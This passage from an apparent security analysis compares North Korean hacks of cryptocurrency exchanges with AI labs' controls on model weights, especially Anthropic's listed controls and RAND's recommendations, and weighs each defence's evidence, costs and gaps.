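In 2025 someone contacted an employee of the exchange BitMEX on LinkedIn and proposed working together on a marketplace for NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. BitMEX's *Beyond the Pond Phish* notes that the approach resembled earlier attacks in the industry. The employee reported the message immediately, according to Sumsub's *BitMEX Prevents North Korean Cyberattack, Exposing Hacker Group Mistakes* (2025), and investigators found malicious code hidden in the project the stranger had shared.

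Sumsub, which sells identity checks, calls the message a job offer, while BitMEX calls it a possible collaboration. The difference could matter because an employee can report a suspicious business proposal without embarrassment, whereas the Binance engineer would have had to admit to looking for another job. BitMEX's success may have depended partly on the pretext the hackers chose.

BitMEX also believes that Lazarus has split into subgroups of unequal skill, with a less capable team often making the first contact and a more sophisticated one taking over after the break-in, as apparently happened at Safe. If that is right, the BitMEX employee faced the weaker part of the operation. That would make the employee's success less impressive, but it would also be a good reason to invest in stopping attacks at first contact.

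OpenAI's existing defences kept the 2024 phishing emails out of its staff's work inboxes. The criminals who tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model in 2026 also failed, though they wanted access to the model rather than its weights.

### Binance's 57 successes

Binance (2026) says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats during the year, including fake job interviews, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised software packages and browser extensions, and false video-meeting applications. Binance could evidently stop some attacks of the same types as the two that led to its $6.3 billion loss. It is unclear whether the 57 include the June infection, which Binance caught but from which the hackers still learned who worked on its wallets.

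Binance's response in June followed the approach it had set out in *The Human Firewall*, which describes isolating devices, reviewing access and resetting credentials to contain an intruder quickly. Binance could also have warned the whole wallet team to expect approaches from strangers, but no published account shows whether it did.

Binance also ran regular mock attacks on its staff. Such exercises can teach people to recognise a suspicious email at work, but the September attack came through a private job search and included two interviews. An employer could hardly imitate that without deceiving staff about job offers, which would probably make them less willing to report real ones.

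The number of attacks matters as much as the quality of the defence. Suppose that a company stops 98% of serious attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 57 attempts succeeds is then:

1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68%

Stopping 99% of attempts would still leave a 44% chance of a break-in. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would have to stop all but about one attempt in 1,100. Real attempts vary in quality and defenders learn from them, so these figures are not an estimate of Binance's risk. But a company that faces more than one attempt a week should assume that an intruder will eventually get in, and needs other defences for when that happens.

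### Defences that limited the damage

Binance received an internal alert when only about 6% of the stolen money had left. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first transfers, before the alert, took almost $400 million. After Binance began investigating, the hackers took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin and the rest mostly through Ethereum.

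If the alert had automatically paused the signing service, Binance might have kept most of its money. But an exchange has reason to be wary of automatic pauses, because it makes so many payments that even a low false-alarm rate could repeatedly interrupt customers' withdrawals. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the wallet at the centre of the theft had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions. An AI lab has an easier choice, because employees seldom need to send a complete set of weights somewhere new, and pausing such a transfer for an hour would inconvenience only a few people.

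The Munchables theft is the closest real test of limiting how fast stolen property can leave. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team thinks the developer returned the money because slow withdrawals from the blockchain made the money hard to move. A thief copying model weights under a strict upload limit would have a similar problem.

At Safe, two-factor authentication stopped the intruders from setting up their own access, so they had to use the developer's sessions. This slowed them but did not keep them out. Freezing stablecoins saved more money than any other measure in these cases, but a lab cannot freeze stolen model weights.

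There is little public evidence from exercises, and most of it is discouraging, including Qin and Duan's signing tests and AISI's trials of AI models against a simulated network. Anthropic uses outside testers and simulated attacks to look for weaknesses but published no results from them in 2025. It did report that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its initial design.

The table gives the strongest public evidence for each defence. "Recommended only" includes measures that companies already use but that have no public record of how they performed against a relevant attack.

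| Defence | Strongest public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lists of impostors and identity checks in hiring | Kraken exposed a false applicant | Stopped a real attack |
| Staff reporting strange approaches | BitMEX investigated a malicious project | Stopped a real attack |
| Replacing infected computers and credentials | Binance removed the June intruders, who kept what they had learned | Limited a real attack |
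| Second factor at login | Safe's intruders could not set up their own access | Limited a real attack |
| Delays and caps on withdrawals | The Munchables thief returned the money | Limited a real attack |
| Device-bound sessions | None from these cases | Recommended only |
| Separate machines and independent checks | Radiant and Drift turned to them after their thefts | Recommended only |
| Two-party authorisation for weights | Anthropic uses it | Recommended only |
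| Waiting periods for new packages | The malicious axios versions lasted about three hours | Recommended only |
| Limits on internal AI tools | None from these cases | Recommended only |
| Upload limits for weights | Anthropic uses them | Recommended only |

### Protecting logins

A hardware security key is a small device that proves who is signing in. It ties its response to the genuine website's address, so a fake login page receives nothing an attacker can use elsewhere. None of the main North Korean thefts is known to have depended on a fake login page, so they provide little evidence about how well these keys work. In the Ginco and Safe breaches, the hackers took session tokens from people who had already signed in.

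A device-bound session works only on one computer, which guards against hackers stealing the session and using it elsewhere. The computer holds a secret that should never leave it, and has to keep proving that it still has the secret. Hackers who control that computer can still use the session, but only from a machine that the company can monitor and disconnect.

### Separate machines and independent checks

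A company can give staff one computer for sensitive approvals and another for email, outside files and unfamiliar code. At Radiant, this would have kept the infected PDF away from the devices developers used to sign transactions. It would not have protected Bybit, whose signers saw a page that the hackers had altered at its source.

A program from a different supplier, running on a different machine, can independently work out what a request would do, and the approver can compare its result with what the main screen shows. This check fails if both programs get their information from the same compromised source, or if approvers stop comparing because the results have always matched.

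Two-party authorisation at an AI lab would be stronger if the second person saw which file is about to move, how large it is and where it is going, as recorded by the storage system. A description written by the person asking for approval is not enough, since an intruder may be using that person's account.

Law firms and security companies widely recommend such measures. Crowell & Moring, for example, advised clients after the Drift theft to treat high-risk approvals, access rules and hiring checks as core security. The advice is sensible but is not evidence of how well any particular measure works.

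### New software packages

A company that waits before installing new packages gives others time to find problems. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious axios versions, which npm removed after about three hours. It would not have stopped X_TRADER, which stayed online for nearly a year. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions. Attackers may try to exploit those exceptions by making their package look like an urgent fix.

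Waiting to install a new release depends on someone else examining it first. If every company waited a week, the security companies that scan new releases would have to find malware without the help of early victims. They spotted the axios malware within the hour, so waiting could still work for popular packages, but an obscure package might attract no attention during that week.

A valid signature on a program shows only that whoever signed it had the publisher's signing key and that nobody has changed the program since. The tainted X_TRADER had a valid signature because the hackers had tampered with it before the publisher signed it. A company learns more if it can also check which source code and build system produced the program. Such a check might have exposed the altered file on Safe's website.

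### Internal AI tools

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The wording suggests that the attackers tampered with the tool, although Binance may only mean that they used it without permission. Greig adds that they could use the infected computer to replace legitimate tools with malicious ones.

Companies should therefore check that the tool can reach only what the employee's current task requires, so that an intruder with one engineer's account cannot use it to enter a colleague's computer. They should also check that other machines will not run the tool if someone has changed it. The first restriction makes the tool less useful, because engineers value AI agents partly for working across many systems. The second is less limiting, but it would not help if the hackers used the unaltered tool.

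### The controls Anthropic lists

Of the labs' disclosures covered here, Anthropic's has the most detailed list of controls on model weights. In May 2025 it said it had added more than 100 controls and described four at length: upload limits, two-party authorisation, approved software lists and stricter review of code changes. It called the upload limits preliminary and more experimental than the others.

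Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls, and the company's August report repeats them. The right-hand column below is an assessment based on the cryptocurrency cases and how each control works, not a list of known faults at Anthropic.

| Control | What it does | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Upload limits | Slow large transfers out of sensitive environments | Slow copying that nobody notices |
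| Two-party authorisation | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Approvers who collude or see the same false information |
| Approved software lists | Stop other programs from running on staff computers | Harmful code that runs inside an approved program |
| Hardware security keys | Make fake login pages useless | Sessions stolen after login |
| Approved devices | Let only computers managed by Anthropic sign in to systems with weights | An infected approved computer |
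| Approved network locations | Reject sensitive operations from elsewhere, even with valid credentials | Intruders working from inside an approved location |
| Hourly sign-in | Shortens the life of privileged cloud sessions | Malware that steals each new session |
| Storage restrictions | Stop staff and programs from saving weights outside protected cloud storage | Copies that leave by another route |
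| Network segmentation | Keeps sensitive systems apart from the rest | Accounts and tools with access to both |
| Central monitoring | Collects records and flags unusual activity | Activity that looks normal, or a slow response |

Several of these controls address weaknesses that the North Korean hackers exploited. Hourly sign-in alone might not have stopped the intruders at Safe, who kept obtaining new sessions. The rule on network locations would have hindered them more, because they connected through a commercial privacy service. Anthropic says the rule is meant to make stolen tokens useless from an attacker's own systems.

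Anthropic's approved software list would also have made a fake coding test harder to run, but in 2025 the company claimed only that the list and its malware detection together block "less sophisticated malware". The list could have blocked the malware that Binance's security software missed, but only if that malware needed to start an unapproved program.

Under Anthropic's two-party authorisation, an employee who needs access to weights signs in with a physical key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request at that moment, and the permission expires automatically. Such a system would make it less likely that hackers find a standing permission like the one in the Ronin attack, which was still active months after it should have ended.

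This approval covers requests from people. The servers that answer Anthropic's customers have to read the weights all day, and nobody could approve each use by hand. Binance's signing service had the same constraint. Against an intruder who controls such a server, upload limits matter more than a second approver.

Anthropic has not published its upload limits or how long it would take to copy a model. In 2025 it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. By February 2026 it said that the limits made large-scale copying slower and easier to detect. Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data left its systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to problems.

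ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic did not identify which six of the ten controls have the caveats it withheld in August. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. That is normal in a growing company, but an intruder may need only one such exception, as at Ronin.

### How the list compares with RAND's advice

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to the weights. Anthropic's storage restrictions, monitoring and two-party authorisation serve these aims. RAND also recommends several layers of defence and testing by outsiders who imitate real attackers, and Anthropic says it uses both. Without the test results, people outside the company can confirm that it has adopted the measures but not that they work.

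Insiders are a clearer gap. RAND advises labs to set up insider-threat programmes, and Anthropic has hired counterintelligence staff. But Anthropic's security standard for weights excludes sophisticated insiders, whom the company defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or are allowed to request temporary access. Anthropic therefore doesn't promise to withstand theft by the employees best placed to copy the weights.

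RAND also recommends confidential computing, which uses hardware features to protect data while a computer is working on it. Even someone who controls the server should be unable to read the weights. Anthropic's ten controls do not include this, though the company may be using or developing it without saying so.

Such hardware should protect model weights better than it protects cryptocurrency. Binance lost its money without any known leak of its private keys, and an intruder who can use a signing service can take everything in the wallet without copying the keys. But an intruder who can only send questions to a model does not get the weights.

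RAND recommends stronger measures against the most capable state attackers: physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, special hardware that lets people use a model without reading its weights, and completely isolated networks for research. Anthropic's upload limits are restrictions within its network, not physical ones. The company wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks cut off from the internet, and that its upload limits were a step towards this.

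### What other labs disclose

Less is public about other labs. OpenAI's notices on package attacks and the press reports about restricted offices at OpenAI and Meta describe measures that protect software and confidential research, but contain little about who can copy a model's weights or how fast.

The other labs are not necessarily less secure. A lab could have better controls than Anthropic and prefer not to list them. Without revealing technical details, a lab could still usefully disclose, for example, how long it would take to copy its largest model under its upload limits, how many employees can request access, and how far outside testers got in their most recent attempt.

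### The cost to research

Some of these defences disrupt work very little. An engineer who has to sign in with a hardware key every hour loses a few minutes a day. In most cases, a lab can wait a day for a new package without anyone noticing. Two-party authorisation also causes little disruption if people rarely need to handle the weights directly, although it would disrupt the work of a researcher who copies models between systems several times a day much more.

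Security staff cost more. Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security to meet its own standard, and by May 2025 the share was 5.2%, including related roles, near the bottom of that range. The percentage is an imperfect measure of how many people protect model weights, since security staff also protect customers' data and other company secrets.

Code review can slow research because engineers have to wait for a colleague before their changes take effect. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to code connected with weights and security systems. To save time, it uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, although the model reviewer then needs checking too. The company says that its measures do not significantly slow engineering, but it has not published figures.

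Strict upload limits and isolated networks would probably disrupt work the most. Researchers need to move weights and results between systems, and Anthropic uses a growing number of outside computing providers to run its models. Each legitimate transfer must fit under the limit or get an exception.

Inconvenient controls are also less likely to last. Ronin set its approval threshold low because validators were slow, and Drift removed a delay days before the theft, though it has not explained why. A lab under pressure to release its next model would have similar reasons to shorten a waiting period or raise an upload limit, and might not discover the harm until much later. It could reduce this risk by requiring the security team to approve such changes, recording who asked for them and setting a date for restoring the original rule.
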